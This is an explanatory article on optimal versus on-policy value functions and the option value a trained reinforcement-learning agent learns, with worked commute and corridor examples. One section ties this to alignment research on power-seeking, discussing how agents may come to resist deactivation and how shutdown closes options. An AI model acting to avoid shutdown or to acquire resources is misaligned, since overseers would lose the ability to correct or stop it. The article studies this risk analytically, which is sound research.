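# Open options in optimal and on-policy value functions: how much option value a trained agent learns

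## Value functions, critics and options: the background

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a program or a robot, by reward. Nearly all of these methods estimate value functions. A value function gives each situation the total reward that the agent can expect from there onward. That total depends on how the agent will behave, and the two standard kinds of value function make different assumptions about this. The optimal value function assumes the best possible behavior, while the on-policy value function assumes the agent's own behavior, including its habitual mistakes.

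Optimal and on-policy values can differ when the agent has an available course of action that it rarely takes. A faster route home raises the optimal value of standing at the office door even if the person there never uses it, but it raises the on-policy value only to the extent that they do. The option value of the route is the amount by which the value of the situation would fall if the route closed. For a trained agent, that amount depends on which value function its training has approximated, and how well.

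### A commute as a decision process

Suppose a commuter leaves the office every evening. Her state is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, which here means where she is and whether the bus stop has rental bikes (in this example, it always does). An action is what she does in one ten-minute step. At the office door, she can walk to the bus stop, ten minutes away, or accept a colleague's lift, which gets her home in forty minutes. At the stop, she can wait for the bus and be home in fifty minutes, or take a bike and be home in twenty. Each step gives a reward, which is 10 if she reaches home on that step and 0 otherwise. Her policy, written π, is the rule she uses to pick an action in each state, and it can be random. She always walks to the stop, where she takes the bus nine evenings out of ten and a bike otherwise.

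Because the current state holds everything relevant to the future, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 per step, getting home from the stop by bike is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and by bus 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56. From the office door, the lift is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

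*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, and it favors rewards that come soon. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.9 it lasts about ten steps on average. Discounting affects the value of open options because a reward that an option would bring k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic, and rewards from later actions don't count.

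### Two value functions and their Bellman equations

The on-policy value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent goes on following π:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The optimal value is the highest on-policy value that any policy could achieve there:

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi(s)$$

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the on-policy value V^π and the optimal value V* in a single definition. Each state has a reward, and a policy's value is the sum over states of that reward times the expected number of visits to the state, with later visits discounted. V* is the maximum of these sums over all policies. It is therefore V^π for the best π, and it can never be lower than the value of the agent's actual policy.

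For the commuter at the bus stop, V^π = 0.9 × 6.56 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.80, while V* = 9. The gap can be much wider, as in a five-by-five grid used in textbooks. Leaving one square of the grid gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent four squares away. Another square gives a smaller bonus, and bumping into the edge brings a small penalty. With γ = 0.9, the best square has a value of 8.8 under a random policy and 24.4 under an optimal one.

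Action values split the same question one step later. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π after that. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and behaving optimally after that. At the bus stop, "take a bike" has the value 9 on both measures, even though the commuter seldom does it, because an action value takes the first action as given. The difference shows up one step earlier, at the office door:

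| Action at the office door | Q^π | Q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the stop | 0.9 × 6.80 = 6.12 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.10 |
| Take the lift | 7.29 | 7.29 |

She should take the lift if she compares the on-policy numbers, but walk to the stop and ride if she compares the optimal ones. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things, which informal explanations tend to confuse. In an interview with Turner on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, the host Daniel Filan explains a Q-value as a measure of "how well you can achieve your goal" after a given action. That is a fair description of Q* but not of Q^π, which measures how well the agent will do rather than how well it could do.

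Both functions obey a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Write R(s, a) for the expected reward of an action and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that it leads to state s′. The on-policy equation is

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

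and the optimality equation is

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big]$$

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gets the second from the first with one substitution, a maximum over actions in place of the average over the policy. The rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay as they were. The same substitution works for action values, where it applies to the action after the given one:

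$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Replacing the policy's average with a maximum changes how unused options count. The on-policy equation weights each action by π(a | s), so an action that the agent never takes drops out of the sum, however good it is. The optimality equation doesn't include the policy, and only the best action counts, as if the agent were certain to take it. An extra option therefore changes V* only if it is the best action at some point. Both equations are recursive, so the same weighting applies at every later state. An action three decisions away affects V^π only in proportion to the probability that the agent reaches that state and then takes the action.

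### Critics, bootstrapping and cached values

The commuter's numbers came from a known timetable. A learning agent usually has no timetable and has to estimate values from experience. Many agents do this with two learned parts, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook whose coverage extends to language models, describes as an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates value, and its estimates steer the training of the actor. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action in state s, receives a reward r and lands in s′. Training then computes how much better or worse this went than the critic's estimate for s, which we can write V̂(s):

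$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

If δ is positive, training raises V̂(s) a little and makes the action more likely in that state. If δ is negative, it does the reverse.

Suppose the commuter's critic has learned V^π accurately, and one evening she tries the lift. After ten minutes she is in the car with thirty minutes to go, a state worth 8.1. The error is 0.9 × 8.1 − 6.12 = +1.17, so training makes the lift more likely. Trying a bike at the stop would give a larger positive error (9 − 6.80 = +2.20), so training would make that more likely too, and V^π at the stop would rise toward 9. But this can happen only on evenings when she goes to the stop, and the lift takes her somewhere else. The on-policy value changes with the policy, and whether it ever reaches the optimal value depends on which states the changing policy visits.

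The target in this update, r + γV̂(s′), includes another of the critic's own estimates, V̂(s′). Updating one estimate toward a target that includes another is called bootstrapping. With a Monte Carlo method, we instead wait until the commuter gets home and use the return she actually received. Real returns contain no error from other estimates, but they vary a lot from one evening to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives much lower variance as a main reason for adding a critic to a method that learns from raw returns.

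On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy that produced the data, while off-policy learning estimates the value of a different policy. For example, the commuter who mostly takes the bus could learn the value of always cycling off-policy, provided that her record includes some bike rides. Both kinds of learning can use bootstrapping, so we can't tell which policy's value a critic is learning just from knowing that it bootstraps.

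A cached value is an estimate that training has stored in a table or in the weights of a network, so the agent can read it out without working through the future again. The term is common in neuroscience. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) defines caching as tying an action or situation to "a scalar summary of its long-run future value". It contrasts caching with tree search, which builds its predictions afresh by chaining together the consequences of each step. A cached value takes little computation to use, but it no longer contains the outcomes that produced it. The commuter's 6.80 for the bus stop, for example, has no separate entry for the bike. If the city took the bikes away, the 6.80 would fall only after enough evenings at the stop, and with bootstrapping the estimate for the office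 door would lag further behind.

Experiments on rats show what this looks like in behavior. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and test whether the rats still press. No food comes during the test, so the rats can't learn anything new from it. In the results that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats pressed much less. Rats with long training on one lever and one food kept pressing, as one would expect if a stored value drove the behavior. But rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the change even after long training. Caching is therefore a hypothesis that explains some rat behavior under some conditions, whereas an artificial critic caches values by design.

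*Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine and energy use, points out that habits built on cached values do not reflect an animal's current motivation but still change with new learning. Until that learning happens, the old value can override a newer goal. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review of research on health behavior, gives the example of a smoker who resolves to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but still finds the sight of a cigarette packet hard to resist.

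### What "option" means, and why alignment researchers ask

Reinforcement learning has a technical sense of "option" that has little to do with option value. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses the word for a policy that an agent follows over a stretch of time, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. Such an option packages many small actions as one large one. In "option value", the word has its everyday meaning of a course of action open to the agent from a state, whether or not the agent ever exercises the option by taking it. Turner and colleagues make this everyday sense exact by identifying the options at a state with the different patterns of future visits that the available (non-random) policies could produce from it. A state that the agent can never leave has one such pattern, while a state where it can either stay put or move back and forth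 to a neighbor has two. The optimal value is the best score among these patterns, and the on-policy value of a non-random policy is the score of the pattern it produces.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, care about learned option value because it may affect what an agent protects. Turner and colleagues write that many of these researchers expect most advanced agents to have worrying incentives to resist deactivation and acquire resources, since both help with a wide range of goals. They proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open in many environments, but left the step from optimal to learned policies to future work. That step depends partly on what the learned values include. If a cached estimate comes to guide behavior by itself, as it seems to in the overtrained rat, the agent will protect whatever the estimate includes and give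 up the rest without resistance. Shutdown closes every option at once. Under optimal values, the agent loses everything it could have earned by following its best plan, whereas under on-policy values it loses only what it was going to earn. The on-policy loss may still be large enough to make shutdown worth avoiding, but it includes little or nothing for options the agent would never have used.

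## Computing what an open option adds to each value

In the commute example, every value depended on travel times and discounting as well as the choice of route. A smaller, artificial example isolates the choice so that we can check every value by hand.

An agent in a corridor can enter a side room, which gives a reward of 0.6, or a hall with three doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.2, the middle door 0.5 and the right door 0.8. The episode ends when the agent receives a reward. The environment is deterministic and there is no discounting (γ = 1), so the return equals that reward.

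The optimal value of the hall is 0.8. But suppose the agent is in the habit of taking the middle door. Then the on-policy value of the hall is 0.5, and the two kinds of action value disagree in the corridor, as they did at the commuter's office door:

| Action in the corridor | Q^π | Q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the side room | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Enter the hall | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An agent that compares on-policy values prefers the side room, which is the right choice as long as the habit lasts. If the agent compared optimal values but kept its habit, it would enter the hall because the hall's optimal value is 0.8, but it would receive only 0.5.

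### Why an extra option never lowers the optimal value

Take any decision process M and add one action in one state to get a new process M′. Every policy for M is also a policy for M′, one that never takes the new action. Its value is the same in both, because its return depends only on the rewards and transitions of the actions it takes. The policies for M′ therefore include all the old ones with their old values, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller:

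$$V^*_{M'}(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi(M')} V^\pi_{M'}(s) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi(M)} V^\pi_M(s) = V^*_M(s)$$

This holds in every state, including states far from the new action. It also means removing an action never raises V*, so option value under V* is never negative. The proof assumes that the new action changes nothing else. If building a fourth door lowered the payment behind the right door, V* could fall.

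To find out whether V* actually rises, we only need the old values. Compute what the agent would get by taking the new action once and behaving optimally in the old process from then on:

$$R(s, a_{\text{new}}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{new}})\, V^*_M(s')$$

If this is more than V*_M(s), the optimal value of s goes up, because we have just described a way to get more than the old value. If it isn't, the maximum in the optimality equation is unchanged, so the old V* still solves the equation and every state keeps its value. A new door in the hall therefore changes V* only if taking it is worth more than 0.8.

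*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), a paper on compact decision-tree policies, applies the superset argument to new actions that only choose at random among the existing ones, and also proves that such actions never raise V*. A policy that used one could get the same return in the original process by randomizing over the old actions, and no randomized policy beats the best deterministic one. So a lever in the hall that opened one of the three doors at random would be worth 0.5, and V* would stay at 0.8.

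### What the same change does to the on-policy value

The proof doesn't carry over to V^π, because V^π contains no maximum. V^π isn't even defined for the enlarged hall until we specify how the agent chooses among four doors, since its policy only covers the original three.

Suppose the agent takes the new action with probability p and scales down the probabilities of its old actions in proportion. If it can't come back to the same state later, the new value is

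$$V^\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = (1-p)\,V^\pi_{\text{old}}(s) + p\,Q^\pi(s, a_{\text{new}})$$

The on-policy value rises if the new action is better than the agent's current average and falls if it is worse. It stays the same if the agent never takes the new action (p = 0) or if the action is exactly as good as the average. V* rises only if the new action is better than the best existing one.

The next table compares the habitual agent with a random chooser, which opens each available door with equal probability. All values are for the hall.

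| Change to the hall | V* | V^π, habitual agent | V^π, random chooser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove the right door (0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Add a door paying 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Add a door paying 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Add a door paying 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Removing the best door lowers V* by 0.3 and does not change the habitual agent's value. Adding a worthless door leaves V* unchanged but lowers the random chooser's value by 0.125, because a quarter of its visits now end with no reward. Adding a door with a reward of 0.7 raises the random chooser's value, even though no optimal policy would use that door. Adding a door with a reward of 1.0 makes the hall worth 0.625 to the random chooser, compared with 0.6 for the side room, so its best move in the corridor is now to the hall. The habitual agent's value does not change even when the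 added door has twice the reward the agent gets.

Both agents have a value of 0.5 in the original hall, so we can't tell from that number alone how a new door would change an agent's value. We also need to know the agent's policy.

The rule about the average depends on the new action displacing the old ones in proportion to how often the agent took them. Suppose an agent splits its visits evenly between the middle and right doors, for a value of 0.65, and then moves all its right-door visits to a new door worth 0.7. The new door is better than the agent's average, but the hall's value falls to 0.6.

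When we remove an action that the agent does use, we similarly have to know what it does instead. If the middle door closes, V* stays at 0.8. The habitual agent might switch to the left door and lose 0.3, so the middle door's on-policy option value would be 0.3. Or it might switch to the right door and gain 0.3, which would make the option value negative, at −0.3. Option values can't be negative under V*.

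### The best option counts, not the number of options

Extra options never lower V*, but with one known reward function and no uncertainty, they raise it only if the optimal policy would use them. The hall is worth 0.8 whether it has one door, three or a thousand, as long as the best door is worth 0.8. A hall with one door worth 0.8 is therefore worth more than a hall with a thousand doors each worth 0.79.

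Even a second copy of the best door adds nothing to V*. If two doors paid 0.8, closing either one would leave V* unchanged, but closing both would lower it by 0.3. The pair's option value under V* is therefore greater than the sum of the two doors' individual option values, which are both zero.

What a missing action costs an optimal agent depends on how good a substitute is available. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019), which studies agents that gain new actions over time, puts an upper limit on this cost. The setting is one in which similar actions have similar effects, so that we can speak of the distance between two actions. Let ε be the greatest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, ρ the rate at which outcomes can change with distance, and R_max the largest reward. Then the best policy for the available actions falls short of the best policy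 for all actions by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, \rho\, \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, R_{\max}$$

The number of actions doesn't appear in this limit. A hundred near-copies of one action leave ε almost as large as a single copy does, but a few well-spread actions can make it small. In the same setting, *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) reports that the change in optimal performance from adding new actions eventually goes to zero.

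The number of options does matter in Turner and colleagues' work on power-seeking, because they average V* over many possible reward functions. Suppose we draw the payment behind each door independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let an optimal agent see the payments before it chooses. On average it gets 1/2 from a hall with one door, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Each door adds something because under some draws it is the best one. For any single draw, V* is still just the payment behind the best door. (Payments that vary from visit to visit and that the agent learns before choosing have a similar effect.)

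Some courses of action add nothing even to this average. Turner and colleagues give the example of alternating forever between two states when the agent could stay in either. Alternating is never strictly better than staying in the state with the higher reward, so deleting it doesn't change V* for any reward function.

An appendix on suboptimal agents shows how much the average depends on the agent's ability to choose. In its example, there are five possible end states, and the agent can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If the end states' rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], an agent with a uniformly random policy gets the average of a single draw, 1/2. Once it knows how to reach three of the end states, it gets the expected maximum of three draws, 3/4. With all five, it gets 5/6. The environment offers the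 same options in every case, so the gain comes entirely from a better policy.

### The gap as a sum of losses

The random chooser and the habitual agent both fall 0.3 short of V* in the hall. In longer tasks the shortfall builds up over many decisions, and we can write it as a sum with one term for each. Define the loss from taking action a in state s as

$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

This is how much value the agent loses by taking a once and behaving optimally afterwards. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) call it the suboptimality gap in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*. It can't be negative, because V*(s) is the largest of the Q*(s, a) values. In the hall, the loss is 0.6 for the left door, 0.3 for the middle one and 0 for the right one.

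Now let the agent start in state s₀ and pick a₀ from its policy π. Since V^π(s₀) is the average of Q^π(s₀, a₀) over the agent's choices, we can add and subtract Q*(s₀, a₀):

$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^*(s_0) - Q^*(s_0,a_0)\big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^*(s_0,a_0) - Q^\pi(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

The first term is the expected loss from the first action. In the second term, both action values contain the same immediate reward, which cancels, and the same probabilities for the next state. What remains is γ times the expected value of V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁), the original difference one step later. Applying the same step to s₁, then s₂ and so on gives

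$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

After T steps, the remainder is γᵀ times the difference at s_T. It goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, and it is zero once the episode has ended. The gap between optimal and on-policy value is therefore the expected discounted sum of the agent's losses along its own path.

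Zhang and colleagues derive the undiscounted version for episodes of fixed length, then add up the episodes of a whole training run. The total reward a learning agent is expected to forgo is the sum, over all actions, of the loss from each action multiplied by the expected number of times the agent takes it. An agent that takes the middle door on each of 100 visits to the hall forgoes 100 × 0.3 = 30. This holds for any learning algorithm because the derivation does not depend on where the policy came from.

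We can check the formula on the two-step task formed by the corridor and the hall. The optimal value of the corridor is 0.8. Entering the side room has a loss of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and entering the hall has none, since an agent in the hall can still get 0.8. All three agents below take the middle door whenever they are in the hall.

| Behavior in the corridor | V^π of the corridor | Expected loss in the corridor | Expected loss in the hall | Gap |
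| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always enters the hall | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always enters the side room | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Enters each half the time | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In every row, the two losses add up to 0.8 − V^π. The agent that always enters the side room never reaches the hall, so its whole loss comes from the corridor. Given its habit, entering the side room was the better choice, because the agent would have got only 0.5 in the hall. But the losses assume optimal behavior afterwards, so avoiding the hall counts as giving up 0.8.

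### The same gap along the optimal path

The sum of losses is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help* (2026) attributes to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for discounted rewards and any two policies. With the roles of the two policies reversed, the lemma gives the same gap as a sum along the optimal policy's path, scored by the agent's own values:

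$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)\big)\right]$$

Each term is an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behavior in that state. For the agent that always enters the side room, the advantages along the optimal path are 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for entering the hall and 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for then going through the right door. They add up to 0.2, as before.

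The negative term explains how an agent can get stuck, as the commuter could if she always took the lift. Entering the hall would be a mistake according to the agent's on-policy values, but the improvement of 0.3 is available only inside.

Kakade and Langford describe this as a mismatch between two ways of weighting states. A small change in the policy improves performance in proportion to its advantages in the states that the agent visits, whereas the distance from the optimum depends on advantages in the states that an optimal policy visits. They prove that if no policy has an average advantage of ε or more over the states that the agent visits, the agent's performance is within ε/(1 − γ) times a ratio of the optimum. This ratio is the largest value, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state divided by how often the agent does. For an agent that never enters the hall,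 the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. They propose starting the agent from a wider spread of states, which here would mean sometimes starting it in the hall.

### When the gap is zero

Losses are never negative, so they can't cancel each other out. The gap at a state s is zero exactly when the agent, starting from s, takes only optimal actions in every state it can reach by following its policy. It doesn't have to choose the same actions as any particular optimal policy. If two doors each gave a reward of 0.8, an agent could alternate between them and still have no gap.

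The agent also doesn't have to behave well in states it never reaches. Suppose the side room gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.6. An agent that always entered it would have no gap in the corridor, even if it would still take the middle door in the hall, where its gap would be 0.3. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) argues similarly that, to get the optimal return, an agent doesn't need to learn the difference between similar actions in states it could reach only by taking very bad actions.

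Even when the gap is zero, an option can have different values under the two value functions. An agent that always takes the right door has V^π = V* = 0.8 in the hall. If the right door closes, V* falls to 0.5, but V^π falls to 0.2 if the agent takes the left door instead. The right door's option value was therefore 0.3 under V* and 0.6 under V^π.

In general, optimal option value minus on-policy option value equals the gap between V* and V^π before the removal minus the gap after it. For the agent with the middle-door habit, closing the right door reduces the gap from 0.3 to zero, so V* gives the door 0.3 more option value than V^π does. For the agent that relied on the right door and chose a poor replacement once it closed, the gap grows from zero to 0.3, so V^π gives the door 0.3 more.

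## Which value each training method learns

An agent's value estimates converge to the values its updates move them toward. To compare the methods on the corridor and the hall, suppose that from the corridor the agent enters the side room 90% of the time and the hall 10% of the time. In the hall, it takes the middle door 90% of the time and the right door 10% of the time, and it never takes the left door. The on-policy value of the hall is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, and that of the corridor is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.593. The optimal value of both is still 0.8.

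### Monte Carlo, temporal-difference learning and Sarsa

A Monte Carlo method moves the estimate for each visited state toward the return G that followed the visit:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\,[\,G - \hat V(s)\,]$$

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 1/n on the nth visit, the estimate is the plain average of the returns so far. The agent's policy produced those returns, so the average converges to V^π, which is 0.53 for the hall. Separate averages for each door would converge to Q^π, which is 0.5 for the middle door and 0.8 for the right one. The left door would keep its initial estimate because it has no returns to average.

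Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step, using the same error δ as the commuter's critic:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,]$$

The agent draws its action from π and the environment draws the next state, so the average target is the right-hand side of the on-policy Bellman equation. Only V^π makes the average error zero in every state. For a fixed policy and a table of estimates, TD learning converges to V^π if the agent keeps visiting every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

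Monte Carlo and TD learning can disagree when there is little data. Suppose ten episodes pass through the hall. Nine start there, one starts in the corridor, and the agent takes the right door only in the one from the corridor. Monte Carlo gives the corridor a value of 0.8, the return from that single episode. TD learning, repeated on the same ten episodes until its estimates settle, gives 0.53 because it uses all ten visits to the hall. The TD figure is the better guess about what follows from entering the hall, since what the agent does there doesn't depend on how it arrived. The 0.8 is an on-policy estimate from one lucky episode, although it may look like an optimal value.

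Sarsa learns action values the way TD learning learns state values. It is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update.

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \hat Q(s',a') - \hat Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. When it enters the hall, the target is about 0.5 on nine visits out of ten and 0.8 on the tenth, so the estimate for entering the hall settles around 0.53. (Q-learning, an off-policy method, would use the best door's estimate whichever door the agent took.)

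### Policy improvement closes the gap

None of these updates would bring the estimates to 0.8 unless the policy changed. Q^π contains the information needed for the first change, because it assigns 0.8 to the right door however rarely the agent takes it. V^π includes the value of less usual actions only to the extent that the policy already takes them.

Policy improvement uses this difference. Compute Q^π, then switch to a new policy π′ that takes the action with the highest Q^π in each state. The new policy can't be worse anywhere. By construction Q^π(s, π′(s)) is at least V^π(s), so following π′ for one step and then going back to π does no harm. The same is true at the next state, and the one after that:

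$$V^\pi(s) \le Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,r_0 + \gamma V^\pi(s_1)\,] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^\pi(s_2)\,] \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}(s)$$

If the switch gains nothing in any state, V^π already satisfies the optimality equation and equals V*. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so repeated evaluation and improvement must get there in the end. Starting with our agent, it takes two rounds:

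| Policy | V^π of the corridor | V^π of the hall | Q^π of entering the hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.593 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| After one improvement | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After two improvements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first round, the agent learns to take the right door but also stops entering the hall, because it values staying out at 0.6 and entering at 0.53. Entering the hall looks worthwhile only after the second evaluation. Taking the right door from the corridor requires two unfamiliar choices in a row, and the agent fully values the first only once it has learned the second. A plan with more such choices can take as many rounds to learn as it has choices.

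This calculation evaluated every action in every state. A real agent learns only from the states it visits and the actions it takes, and it usually changes its policy gradually. If it takes the right door on a fraction q of its visits to the hall and the middle door otherwise, the hall is worth 0.5 + 0.3q, which exceeds the side room's 0.6 only when q is above one third. Our agent starts with q at one tenth. Until q passes one third, the side room has the higher on-policy value, and each update toward the side room leaves the agent fewer visits to the hall in which to practice taking the right door.

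Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks of the brain as combining a learned model of the world with a learned value function. He wrote that the brain adjusts its values by a rule resembling TD learning, which is "a simple equation / mechanism, not an intelligent force with foresight". He was replying to a commenter who suggested that the value function might learn to defer to the world model's guesses about expected utility, because doing so lets the agent accomplish difficult long-range tasks that yield reward. His reply would also apply to the similar idea that a value function could credit the whole plan earlier because this would help the agent.

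I think the equations above bear Byrnes out, at least for artificial critics.

The TD error has no term for what the agent could achieve if an estimate were higher. The estimate for entering the hall goes up after the agent has taken the right door, and in proportion to how often it does so. The commenter's outcome could still happen, but more slowly. If an agent sometimes acts on its world model's predictions and gets more reward when it does, ordinary updates will raise the value of acting that way. Byrnes acknowledged that the thought of high expected utility could itself acquire a high value, but attributed any such value to past rewards.

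### When Sarsa reaches the optimal values

If the policy improves while Sarsa is learning, the estimates track Q^π as it changes. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proves that these estimates converge to Q* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its policy becomes greedy in the limit. This second condition means that the probability of taking any action other than the one with the highest estimated value goes to zero.

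The proof splits Sarsa's target into Q-learning's target and a correction:

$$r + \gamma \hat Q(s',a') = r + \gamma \max_b \hat Q(s',b) + \gamma\big[\hat Q(s',a') - \max_b \hat Q(s',b)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the negative of the estimated loss from the agent's next action. As the agent stops taking inferior actions, the term's average goes to zero, and Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. On-policy learning therefore learns optimal values only because the behavior it evaluates has become optimal.

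The two demands on exploration conflict. Singh and colleagues show that an agent can satisfy both by acting at random with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The sum of c/n grows without limit, but very slowly. With c = 0.5, a million visits to the hall would include about seven random choices, or between two and three for each door.

If exploration never fades, Sarsa can still converge, though to a lower value. Singh and colleagues consider agents that rank actions by estimated value and choose each rank with a fixed probability. The estimates then converge to the values of the best policy that such an agent can follow. An agent that took its top-ranked door 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent would learn 0.71 for the hall. When the values are stored in a table, lasting exploration doesn't stop Sarsa from finding the right door, but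 it lowers the learned value because the agent keeps taking the other two some of the time.

Large networks meet few of the conditions for reaching Q*:

| Condition in the proof | In a large network |
| --- | --- |
| A separate table entry for each state and action | States share weights, so an update for one changes the estimates for others |
| Infinitely many trials of every action in every state | A long text almost never recurs word for word, so most states get one visit or none |
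| A policy that becomes greedy in the limit | Training stops after a fixed budget, perhaps with the policy still random, or long after it has settled on a habit |
| Step sizes with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares | Training takes a finite number of steps, on a schedule chosen for speed and stability |
| A route from every state to every other | Some actions are irreversible, although restarting episodes can help |

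The last condition matters especially for options, because an agent that can permanently close an option may never get the further trials needed to correct a bad estimate of its value.

The simplest replacement for the table is linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. According to *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, a paper from 2022, the proof that standard linear Sarsa converges dates from 2008. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (posted in 2026) gives a proof of this kind, which requires the agent to keep a minimum probability on every action and to change its policy smoothly as the weights change. This means exploration must continue, whereas the table proof requires it to fall to zero, so we can't simply combine the two proofs into a guarantee of convergence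 to Q*. Neither proof covers the nonlinear networks that most current agents use.

### Actor-critic methods and PPO

An actor-critic method keeps a separate policy and adjusts its weights θ along an estimate of

$$g = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\Big]$$

where Â estimates the advantage, Q^π − V^π. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, compute Â by adding up the critic's errors along the path that the agent took:

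$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0, this is a single TD error. With λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel and leave the actual return minus V̂(s_t), as in a Monte Carlo method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives λ = 0.95 as a common starting point.

A high λ might seem to solve the problem of two unfamiliar choices, because the reward behind the right door reaches the decision in the corridor within one episode. Suppose our agent's critic is accurate, with 0.593 for the corridor and 0.53 for the hall. The advantage estimates for entering the hall are:

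| Door the agent then takes | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle (nine times in ten) | −0.063 | −0.092 | −0.093 |
| Right (one time in ten) | −0.063 | +0.194 | +0.207 |
| Average | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.063 |

With an accurate critic, the advantage estimate averages to the on-policy advantage for any λ, so λ affects only how noisy the estimate is. A high λ makes entering the hall more likely after a lucky episode, but the unlucky episodes outweigh this effect.

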